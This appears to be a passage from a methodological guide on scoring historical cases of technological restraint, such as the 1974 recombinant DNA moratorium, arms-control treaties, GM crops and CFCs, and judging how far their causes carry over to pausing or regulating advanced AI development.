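Temptation scores 2. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon worthwhile experiments. The committee members were active in the field and risked letting someone else do the work first. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other scientists were already planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg himself had given up two years earlier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who argued at a January 1973 meeting on virus research that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that researchers ought to accept some risk. But what the signatories gave up was hardly vital to them, because the technology had no practical application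 yet and they could continue most of their other work.

Compliance scores a 3. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. Berg and Singer go further, writing that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase. The library may be following Berg and Singer, who are not neutral because they helped to organise the conference. Nobody inspected laboratories, and a small experiment would have been easy to hide, which rules out a 4. But the absence of any known breach after so much attention from journalists and historians seems to justify a 3.

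The total is 12 out of 20.

### Scoring the whole regulatory episode

The case can also cover all recombinant DNA research from July 1974 to January 1979. The main decision-maker is then NIH, which wrote the rules and funded much of the work.

The score for stage drops to 1 because, for most of these years, scientists with a suitable laboratory could do the great majority of experiments, and only a short list remained off limits.

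Coverage stays at 3. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the American guidelines. There was also a British set, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how advisers to Europe's molecular biologists compared the two and let each country choose. Congress considered at least a dozen bills but passed none, so no statute bound private companies in the United States. The companies seem to have followed the guidelines anyway, although the histories disagree about why. Cook-Deegan calls their compliance voluntary, while the National Library of Medicine writes that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled it. A 4 would require better evidence about the Soviet Union and other countries outside these arrangements.

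Duration rises to 1, for four and a half years.

Temptation is harder to score. NIH wanted the research to go ahead, and its director, Fredrickson, thought this urgent enough to issue the guidelines before his staff had finished an environmental impact statement. But the agency gave up only some speed, so it probably deserves a 1. The laboratories had more at stake, because whoever came second in the race to copy a mammalian gene could lose the credit and perhaps a patent. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (October 1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer than its California rivals to do similar experiments. A rater who treated the laboratories as the decision-makers might give them a 2.

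Compliance gets a 3 rather than a 4 mainly because those rivals broke the rules. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that an NIH committee had provisionally approved. He apparently did not realise that he also needed the director's certification. A colleague did the same with the growth hormone gene. The university announced the insulin result in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only in September.

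According to the Crimson, the researchers claimed that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their mistake. Cook-Deegan later wrote that Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the plasmid lacked certification, but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. Some of the facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote, and a patent lawsuit had turned up evidence that the original investigators missed. Compliance scores are therefore more likely than other scores to need revising years later.

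The breach did no harm, and NIH certified the plasmid that July. The only other known violation was deliberate, but it falls outside these dates. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He lost several grants and had to resign as head of his department as a result.

| | Moratorium alone | Whole regulatory episode |
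|---|---|---|
| Technology | Two types of experiment | All recombinant DNA research |
| Period | July 1974 to February 1975 | July 1974 to January 1979 |
| Stage | 4 | 1 |
| Coverage | 3 | 3 |
| Duration | 0 | 1 |
| Temptation | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The longer case scores lower because scientists were doing the research for most of that time. The totals differ by only three points, or two if the laboratories count as the deciders. The separate scores show much more clearly than the totals do that one case was a brief halt and the other a long period of regulated work.

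A rater who has not fixed the technology and the dates can easily combine the highest scores from different versions of the case. NIH's guidelines are still in force more than fifty years after the letter, which would give a 4 for duration. Adding that to the moratorium's other scores produces a total of 16, as if the moratorium had lasted half a century. If the rater extends the case to the present, the 4 for duration is fair, but the score for stage should fall to 0 or 1, because most experiments have long been free to go ahead.

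### When a short pause changes later practice

The moratorium's 0 for duration may seem harsh, given what the pause led to. During it, the organisers brought together specialists who rarely met, and at Asilomar many of them took up the idea of biological containment, designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. One group designed a safer virus on paper overnight. NIH's rules then drew on the conference, and Fredrickson found elements of its agreement still in the guidelines fifteen years later.

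The rater can record this by adding a sentence on what changed afterwards and scoring the later rules as a separate case, as above. The score for duration should stay the same, since the halt lasted only seven months. The strength score doesn't measure whether the pause caused those rules. For anyone considering a months-long pause in AI development, the added sentence could well be more useful than the total score.

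### Two common errors

One error is to score an agreement by its fame. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* says Asilomar has become "a byword" for how scientists can reach consensus on a difficult subject. A rater who starts from that reputation may credit the conference with stopping research, when its participants voted to restart it. Even the National Library of Medicine writes that they "endorsed" the moratorium, which is hard to reconcile with the vote Fredrickson describes.

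Berg's earlier decision is much less famous. In 1971 he was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned to warn him of the danger, and that autumn Berg postponed this part of the experiment. He was still holding back when the letter appeared almost three years later. His restraint therefore scores 1 for duration, against 0 for the moratorium, but it scores far lower than the moratorium for coverage because he acted alone. It helps to write down the evidence for each score before reading later accounts of the agreement's importance.

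The other error is to count one fact under two components. "No known violations" is evidence about compliance. It doesn't show that everyone joined the moratorium, since a scientist who never accepted it and had no plans for such experiments would not have broken it either. Counting the absence of violations toward coverage as well would raise the coverage score to 4 and the total to 13 without any new evidence.

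A rater would make the same mistake by lowering the temptation score on the grounds that waiting seven months is not much of a sacrifice. The moratorium already loses four points for its short duration, and the signatories didn't know in July 1974 how long they would wait. They had asked for a conference early the next year, without promising that it would end the pause, and had warned that scientists might have to abandon some of the experiments altogether.

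## Working out why restraint held or failed

A past case is relevant to AI only if whatever caused the restraint then could also cause it for AI. Strength scores don't identify the cause, because two cases can have the same scores and different causes. Suppose two governments each give up the same weapon for twenty years, one because it is too expensive and the other because voters hate it. If a new design halves the price, the first government will probably start again, but the second may not. The rater therefore has to find the causes before scoring transferability.

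Restraint usually holds or fails for several reasons. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s, but it formally gave up the idea in 1968. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a survey of protests against technologies, gives a mixture of reasons. The small arsenal that Sweden planned would have deterred little and might have drawn the country into a war. The ruling Social Democrats wanted the money for the welfare state. Voters also turned against the bomb during the 1960s, and going ahead would have split the party.

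The table lists eleven factors to look for. Finding one of them in a case doesn't show that it made a difference.

| Factor | How it works | What its absence does |
|---|---|---|
| High cost or doubtful feasibility | The actor expects to spend more than it will get back | Only fear, principle or outside pressure can hold the actor back |
| Low military value | A state loses little security by going without | States tend to keep the weapon even if they find it horrible |
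| Available substitutes | The actor can get most of the benefit another way | Users and producers lose the whole benefit, so they resist |
| Few producers | Only a handful of actors have to agree | One holdout can take the lead or supply everyone else |
| A clear difference between permitted and forbidden activity | Everyone knows where the line is and can see who crosses it | Cheats can pass off forbidden work as permitted work |
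| Outside inspection | Each side can check on the others | Each side has to rely on trust, spies or satellites |
| Public opposition | Politicians fear for their votes and companies for their sales | Going ahead costs them little |
| Norms among scientists | Researchers avoid the work and funders turn it down | The work brings prestige, and specialists move into it |
| A visible accident | A memorable event makes the danger concrete | Opponents need some other occasion to mobilise people |
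| Regulators blamed for harm but not credited for benefit | Officials find it safer to refuse than to approve | Officials have more reason to weigh benefits against harms |
| Bureaucratic rivalry | Agencies block a project that would strengthen a rival | A project with a powerful patron gets through more easily |

### Cost, military value and substitutes

Cost is often the real reason for restraint. The US government spent over $1 billion on the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, before the Senate cut off funding in 1971. More than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied against the aircraft, but Harrison thinks technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more.

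Restraint can also raise costs. AI Impacts notes that nuclear power plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them, as most technologies do. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. A rater who finds that a country stopped building reactors because they were expensive should check whether earlier restraint had raised the cost.

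Whether restraint on a weapon holds usually depends most on how useful the weapon is. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to recent treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. They drew on earlier lists of factors by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important. Scharre and Lamberth argue that success depends on how much states want a limit and how feasible it is. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh the weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes and the danger of setting off an arms race. Feasibility depends on whether states can define a clear limit, comply with it and verify that others do, and on how many states have to join.

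Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them won't give up such a decisive advantage. Chemical weapons are less useful, but even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most states have still refrained from using chemical weapons, which Scharre and Lamberth attribute to the suffering these weapons cause and to fear of retaliation.

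The evidence that fear of retaliation restrained states is fairly strong. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes a passage about the Second World War from Scharre's *Army of None*. Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but neither used gas on an enemy that could retaliate in kind. The rater can record fear of retaliation under low military value, because it reduces what a state expects to gain from using the weapon.

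The ban on blinding lasers has held partly because armies have a substitute. The ban forbids lasers that blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily and so can still disable an enemy.

Scharre and Lamberth also conclude that it makes little or no difference whether an agreement is legally binding. Their review is a good source of possible causes but a weaker test of them. They drew their factors from much the same history the factors are supposed to explain, so we should expect a good fit. They also acknowledge that many of the successes involve weapons that were not particularly effective, which states might have neglected anyway.

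### Why rivals rarely agree

Having few producers makes agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union kept treaties with very complicated rules, partly because only two parties had to accept them. But as Crootof points out, one could hardly call a ban successful if most states ratified it and those that make or use the weapon did not.

Simple rules also help. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a much easier rule to settle on than "some gas", which raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Early twentieth-century rules for submarines and bombers allowed attacks on some targets and not others, but in wartime states attacked the forbidden targets too. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on these weapons might have worked. That seems optimistic, given how useful both turned out to be.

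Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals usually refuse to limit their arms, even though both would save money, because inspections reveal too much. A visit that shows a base has no forbidden missiles may also show how to attack the base. Without this risk, a state that intended to comply could prove it by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating alone would not prevent a deal.

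They set this out in a model where state A monitors state B, which might arm in secret. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, B will keep to an agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in a given period, k is what the programme costs, and τ is the chance that A detects it. G is what B gains from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if A detects the programme or if the programme succeeds and becomes public. The left side is therefore B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

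Suppose that λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. Cheating then brings B an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ, so the agreement holds only if τ is at least 37.5%. But if any inspection with more than a 30% chance of catching B would also teach A enough to make an attack worthwhile, B will refuse such inspections. A will refuse anything weaker, so there will be no agreement. If inspectors learned only whether B was complying, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

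Coe and Vaynman then look for this trade-off in three settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Almost all the obstruction was at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover what the head of its navy called "the bareness of the cupboard".

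The most persuasive comparison comes from Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to look for these missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either. A later round settled on narrower inspections, helped by a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing how other missiles worked, and this led to a treaty in 1987. Because the states and the missiles were the same in both rounds, the change in inspections is a more convincing explanation for the treaty, although Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in between.

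The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

Inspections are especially difficult when a weapon resembles something civilians use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. It assesses how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy used the technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier because inspectors may learn about much besides the weapon.

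| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | 2 | States agreed limits, for example on long-range missiles in the 1970s |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | 6 | Some agreements, as with nuclear technology, where states accepted intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | 16 | Many agreements, which usually relied on spying or restricted inspections |
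| Hard to tell apart | Widely | 5 | Almost no agreements, for example on drones or cyber weapons |

The pattern is striking, and studying every technology that meets a stated criterion is better than picking examples. But only two cases fall in the most favourable group, and Vaynman and Volpe concede that several others neither support nor contradict their theory.

The two studies also explain one success differently. A proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the talks of the early 1970s produced limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe stress that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos, so they no longer looked like space rockets on launch pads. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on the visible differences between missiles and space rockets. Both changes probably helped, so a rater should be wary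 of giving either one all the credit.

All this assumes that both sides want an agreement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, doubts that they do, arguing that the United States wants stability while its adversaries want to overturn the existing order. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks another question comes before enforcement, and examines why adversaries do or don't negotiate. Coe and Vaynman would reply to Trachtenberg that hostile aims don't rule out an agreement if each side can detect cheating and respond in time.

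States may also sign for reasons that have little to do with the danger of a weapon. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and its own advantage together when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state that signed mainly for advantage may abandon the restraint once the advantage is gone.

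### Publics, scientists and officials

Public opposition often follows an accident, but it can be hard to tell how much the accident contributed. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power cite Fukushima, and that opponents of vaccine challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. These events may have turned people against the technologies, or people who were already opposed may have picked the most memorable example. A disaster also doesn't guarantee restraint, as the failure of the Baruch Plan soon after Hiroshima showed.

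Scientists seem to have the most influence while a field is young and small. Policymakers defer to what they take to be the scientific view, and a few prestigious people can shape that view. Scientists' influence also crosses borders more easily than national law. But a norm that depends on a few people is fragile. For example, one Nobel laureate was enough to break the taboo on geoengineering research.

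Regulators often have the same lopsided incentives as the ethics boards that could block challenge trials. AI Impacts adds that regulators will rarely be held responsible for refusing something good, and is unsure whether anyone designed the system this way. These incentives can block even very valuable technologies, but only where developers need permission.

The evidence on bureaucratic rivalry is the thinnest. Officials can obstruct restraint as well as technology. During the missile talks of the 1980s, the Soviet armed forces resisted inspections. Political leaders overruled the generals after coming to believe that they mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states may find it easier to give up a new weapon than an established one because fewer officials have a stake in it.

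### How much one cause contributed

A list of causes doesn't distinguish decisive ones from trivial ones. The causal share of a restraining force is how much it raised the probability that the technology would be held back. If protests raised the chance that a government would cancel a project from 60% to 80%, their causal share is 20 percentage points.

Harrison estimated this for several protest movements, counting open letters and lobbying by campaign groups as protest.

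| Outcome | Estimated causal share of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tighter British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, Harvard's geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's turn towards arms control in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, the British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
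| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These figures are rough. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case and asked experts to tell him what he had missed. He also disclosed that he had joined protests about AI.

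His first version measured the influence of protests as 100% minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without them. A commenter called Jobst objected that this overstated their influence, because the restraint may not have been certain even with protests. In the example above, the first measure would give the protests 40 points instead of 20. Harrison accepted the objection and changed the measure to the difference between the probabilities with and without protests. He mentions "some edits" in his reply but doesn't make clear whether he re-estimated each figure, so it is safer to treat the higher ones as upper limits.

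Causal shares do not have to add up to 100. If either protests or a legal problem would have been enough for a funder to cancel a project, removing just one changes nothing, so each has a causal share of zero, even though removing both would have saved the project. If the funder cancelled only because both were present, each has a share of 100. It therefore makes sense to estimate the shares of important combinations as well as single causes.

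### Timing and internal records

The order of events can rule out some explanations. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, published an open letter against SPICE on 26 September 2011. The funder had postponed the balloon test earlier that day, so the letter can't have caused the postponement, though the expectation of such opposition was part of the reason. When the experiment ended for good in 2012, its principal scientist cited a conflict of interest, because several of the engineers had applied for a patent. By contrast, SCoPEx's advisory committee put its test on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council had called for it to be cancelled, which is why Harrison gives protest a larger role in that case.

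Timing can also show that a case should be split into separate cases. Protests in Kazakhstan began in 1989 and forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year. The test site closed in 1991. In 1992 the president suggested keeping nuclear weapons for a while, and the country gave them up only in 1995, after American diplomacy and technical help. There is a strong case that protest closed the test site, but a much weaker case that it removed the weapons.

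Records that officials never expected to become public are better evidence of motive than speeches. In 1983, with no voters to impress, Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings include his officials discussing the threat that inspections posed to the regime. Senior officials in Washington had taken his obstruction of those inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

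### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opinion turned against genetically modified (GM) crops between about 1996 and 1999. By 1999 governments had in effect stopped approving new ones. European farmers now grow about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Lack of profit can't easily explain Europe's restraint on GM crops, since American farmers were planting them. Nor can a lack of corporate power easily explain it. Biotechnology firms spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on a single advertising campaign in Europe. There had also been no GM disaster. The cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease stirred up the public, though neither involved GM crops. Campaigners who had been organising since the 1980s were ready to use these events. Their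 coalition included farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations, and they talked more about injustice than about risk.

Harrison is confident that the protests mattered, but there are other possible causes. Mad cow disease may have damaged trust in food regulators so badly that governments would have stopped approvals anyway. If so, the countries with the worst outbreaks should have turned against GM crops first, even where few people protested. Green parties had also joined coalition governments in France and Germany. If they were the main cause, policy should have changed soon after they took office, and ministry papers should show them pressing for the change. If protest had a separate effect, officials in countries without Green ministers should also have been worrying about the campaigns.

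Europe also lost fairly little by refusing GM crops. It grows almost none, but it still imports many GM products, so it kept some of the benefits. Public opposition was very probably an important cause, but a few hours of reading can't support a range as narrow as 30–50 points.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Environmental groups publicised the idea, and the first American bans followed in 1977. Researchers discovered the ozone hole in 1985. In 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs substantially, and they strengthened the protocol in 1990.

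The early bans came before the discovery of the ozone hole, so the hole wasn't necessary for them. Science and publicity had been enough, at least for a country acting alone. The hole may well have been necessary for the international agreement, but other things had changed by then. DuPont, a leading producer, had realised that worldwide rules could create a profitable market for its substitutes, and it supported the treaty. Scientists advising American government departments were pressing for strict terms. The United States also had good reason to act whatever other countries did. By one estimate, complying alone would have brought it benefits of about $3.5 trillion, including millions of avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion.

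DuPont's role is hard to interpret. The company may have supported regulation because it had substitutes, or developed substitutes because it expected regulation. Its yearly research budgets and sales forecasts would help settle this. If spending on substitutes rose only once new rules looked likely, the substitutes were partly a result of the pressure for restraint, and a rater shouldn't count them as a separate cause.

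A similar doubt applies to the stricter rules of 1990. Friends of the Earth had organised a boycott of products containing CFCs, and the British aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation. Sales figures from before and after the boycott and the companies' board minutes would show whether the companies were responding to customers or to the falling cost of alternatives. Harrison gives protest only 1–10 points here, which seems about right because a major producer and the most powerful government both expected to gain from the restraint. In the GM case the producers fought the restraint, so it is better evidence that public opposition can overcome a determined industry.

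## Scoring how far a case carries over to advanced AI

Closely related technologies can have very different histories of restraint. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments held. After CRISPR–Cas9 arrived, scientists called for a moratorium on editing the DNA of human embryos, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, attributes the earlier success to a small community of researchers who shared norms and discussed fairly narrow safety questions. Embryo editing involved more people, more money and ethical disputes that were harder to settle. Someone who judged only by technical similarity would have expected the later moratorium to hold too.

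In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each. A similarity supports a prediction only if the shared feature helped cause the outcome in the familiar case. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) adds that anyone drawing an analogy should state that causal connection explicitly and check that no critical difference would break it in the new case.

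A similarity between a historical case and advanced AI counts only if it concerns something that made the restraint hold or fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mention that both grew out of scientific breakthroughs. That is true, but it had nothing to do with Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons, so it shouldn't raise Sweden's transferability score.

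### The published criteria

Several people have proposed criteria for comparing past cases with AI, but none has turned the causes of an outcome into a score. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked researcher Jonah Sinick how well policy-makers had handled events that resembled the future arrival of AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives his initial findings, based on six features of AGI. The table shows how two of his cases compare.

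| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| It may become a threat at a time that is hard to predict | Similar, although financial crises recur | Different, because the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has little experience of it | Partly similar; the crisis was new mainly in its scale | Partly similar; nobody had eradicated a disease, but some countries had eliminated smallpox |
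| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Fairly similar, though the coordination was national | Similar in difficulty, but a different kind of problem |
| Preparation may need careful work far in advance | Sinick could not tell | Most of the effort came before the campaign began |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to act | Partly similar; their reputations were at stake, but not their lives | Countries free of smallpox could save money on vaccination |
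| Failure would be a global disaster | Much smaller than AI, but the closest of the cases | About 2 million people a year were dying by 1966 |

MIRI did not rank the cases formally. It called the financial crisis similar enough to give "some small reason" for concern about AGI, and smallpox only somewhat similar. It thought climate change was too different to be very informative, mainly because the harm would fall on poor countries more than on policy-makers, and because MIRI expected far less damage from climate change than from AI.

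The table alone doesn't make the crisis look much more relevant than smallpox. Sinick argues more persuasively from the reasons policy-makers failed to prevent the crisis. Senior officials ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. He thinks overconfidence and buck-passing could also lead people to neglect the risks of AI. This is the kind of causal similarity Hesse had in mind, but the six features don't include it. They also omit what anyone would gain by going ahead with AI and whether rivals could check on each other. These two omissions matter more for judging whether policy-makers could hold AGI back than for Sinick's question of whether they would handle it well.

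Harrison's survey of protests does consider what people gain. He compares cases with AI on two counts, the forces driving the technology and the motives for restraining it, and colours each one green, orange or red according to how closely it resembles AI. He uses the first count to answer Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur who argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity, have always spread, and that AI will too. Harrison replies that electricity came from individual tinkerers, while a handful of very rich companies are building AI amid competition between the United States and China. His reply is limited but seems right, because even if electricity and AI have similar uses, that doesn't show that the same forces would defeat an attempt to restrain them.

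The two counts describe the pressures on each side but don't explain why one side won. Harrison finds that fossil fuels resemble AI in both their drivers and the motives for restraint, yet the world still gets most of its energy from them. He also sets aside the form of restraint, including whether one country acts or many. A reader of his survey pointed out that societies were already using several of these technologies when they turned against them, whereas it may be too late to refuse AGI once people are using it. Harrison agreed, but still thought GM crops might be the best comparison, because companies expected large profits from them and opposition grew without a disaster.

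Maas comes closest to the principle in his essay for Verfassungsblog, where he asks which features helped past restraint and whether AI shares them. The nuclear aircraft, for example, took a long time to develop and wasn't profitable, and he thinks AI mostly lacks features like these. He doesn't say how much each feature helped, and this part of his argument concerns actors who hold back on their own.

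Vermeer considers whether authorities could enforce restraint. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four characteristics: whether the technology poses security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether newcomers find it hard to compete, and whether it depends on physical things that someone can control. Nuclear technology has all four, while encryption has only the first two. The internet depends on equipment that authorities can control, but it seemed to pose little danger when its rules were being developed.

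He then describes three possible futures. If AI proves dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, nuclear governance is the most useful model. If it poses little risk, internet governance is. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he suggests borrowing from genetic engineering and being wary of the methods that governments used on encryption. He helpfully makes the choice of comparison depend on what AI turns out to be like. But he weights his four characteristics equally and leaves out rivalry between states and what an actor gives up by holding back. He also compares ways of governing a technology, which need not restrain it.

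### Naming the form of restraint

The rater first names the form of AI restraint, such as a pause by one company, regulation by one state or an international halt. Carlsmith gives good reasons to expect different scores for each. A company that pauses by itself doesn't have to get anyone's agreement or inspect anyone.

A state can make all its companies stop at once, and it already has institutions for doing so. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. An AI company could similarly explain why its next system was safe to a neutral official, who could keep the company's secrets. Carlsmith also thinks a government that sincerely bans a kind of research can usually deter most of it within its borders, as governments have done with chemical and biological weapons research.

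No such neutral official exists between the United States and China. If an international body had to approve each new system, a country would have to show its methods to staff who might be working for its rival. Leaked secrets could then speed up a hidden project. A halt with no procedure for restarting would be simpler, but Carlsmith thinks states are less likely to accept one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a specific proposal. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. States would also restrict research that made AI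 more capable, but people could go on using existing systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years.

A rater needs less detail than this, but should write down who stops, what they stop and for how long. "An international halt" could mean a two-year ban on very large training runs or a permanent ban on AI research, and a past case may help us judge one of these but be of very little help with the other.

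### Calculating the score

1. Write down the form of AI restraint and the date.
2. List the causes of the past outcome and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Causal shares are a good starting point.
3. Score each cause for how far it is present in AI: 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present.
4. Multiply each weight by its match and add the results.
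5. Check whether the restraint depended on a cause that AI lacks.
6. List the barriers separately.

With n causes, weights w and matches m, the score is

T = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Suppose a government once gave up a weapon mainly because it cost too much, but also because the public opposed it and only a few companies could have built it. A rater wants to know how far this case carries over to a national law that halts AI development. The weights and matches in this example are invented.

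| Cause | Weight | Match with AI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon cost more than it was worth | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The public opposed it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Few companies could build it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.35 |

The score of 0.35 means that about a third of what held the weapon back, by the rater's own weighting, is also present for AI. It is not the probability that the law would work. The score would be lower for one company pausing by itself. Having few producers hardly helps a company that isn't asking anyone else to stop, so the last match falls to 0 and the total to 0.15.

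A match measures whether something in AI would have the same effect as the original cause, even if it looks different. Several works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* compare AI chips with uranium, because developers need large amounts of computing power and few companies supply the chips. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. If inspectors' ability to find nuclear material helped cause the restraint, a match of 0.5 for chips would be reasonable.

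If either of two causes would have been enough by itself to produce the restraint, each has a causal share of zero, and a rater who used those shares directly as weights would drop both. It is better to treat them as one cause and give it the higher of their two matches, since either would be enough. If the restraint needed both causes, the rater should use the lower match.

### When one missing cause overrides the total

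A weighted sum lets a strong match on one cause make up for the lack of another. This makes sense if each cause only made restraint more likely, but not if one of them was necessary for restraint.

A weighted score can be high even when a condition that was essential to the historical case is missing. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a rater might give a weight of 0.4 to both leaders wanting an agreement, 0.4 to there being only two parties, and 0.2 to inspections that revealed little about other weapons. If the United States and China both wanted to halt AI, but nobody had found a way to inspect data centres without exposing military secrets, the matches would be 1, 1 and 0, and the score would be 0.8. That score would be misleading if the United States and the Soviet Union would never have signed without narrow inspections, because the United States and China wouldn't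 sign either.

To fix this, the rater should cap the total at the lowest match among the necessary causes. Here the cap reduces the score from 0.8 to 0. If the match for inspections had been 0.5, the capped score would have been 0.5. The rater should report the score both before and after the cap, because a gap this large shows that better inspection methods would make a great difference.

Raters should use the cap sparingly, since calling a cause necessary is a strong claim. That claim is better supported if similar attempts failed without the cause, as the earlier missile talks did. Raters should also consider whether something else could serve the same purpose for AI. For example, Barnett suggests that satellite images, records of chip sales and analysis of power supplies might partly replace inspections of sensitive sites.

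### Listing the barriers

The formula covers only causes that were present in the historical case, so it misses any barrier to restraint that exists for AI but didn't exist then. There is no historical evidence for how many points to subtract for these barriers, so it seems better to list them beside the score and say whether each would only make restraint harder or could prevent it.

The rater should leave out any barrier that is only the reverse of a cause already scored. For example, a lack of early profits helped to stop the nuclear aircraft. If AI has already scored 0 on that cause because it earns revenue, listing the revenue as a barrier would count the same fact twice.

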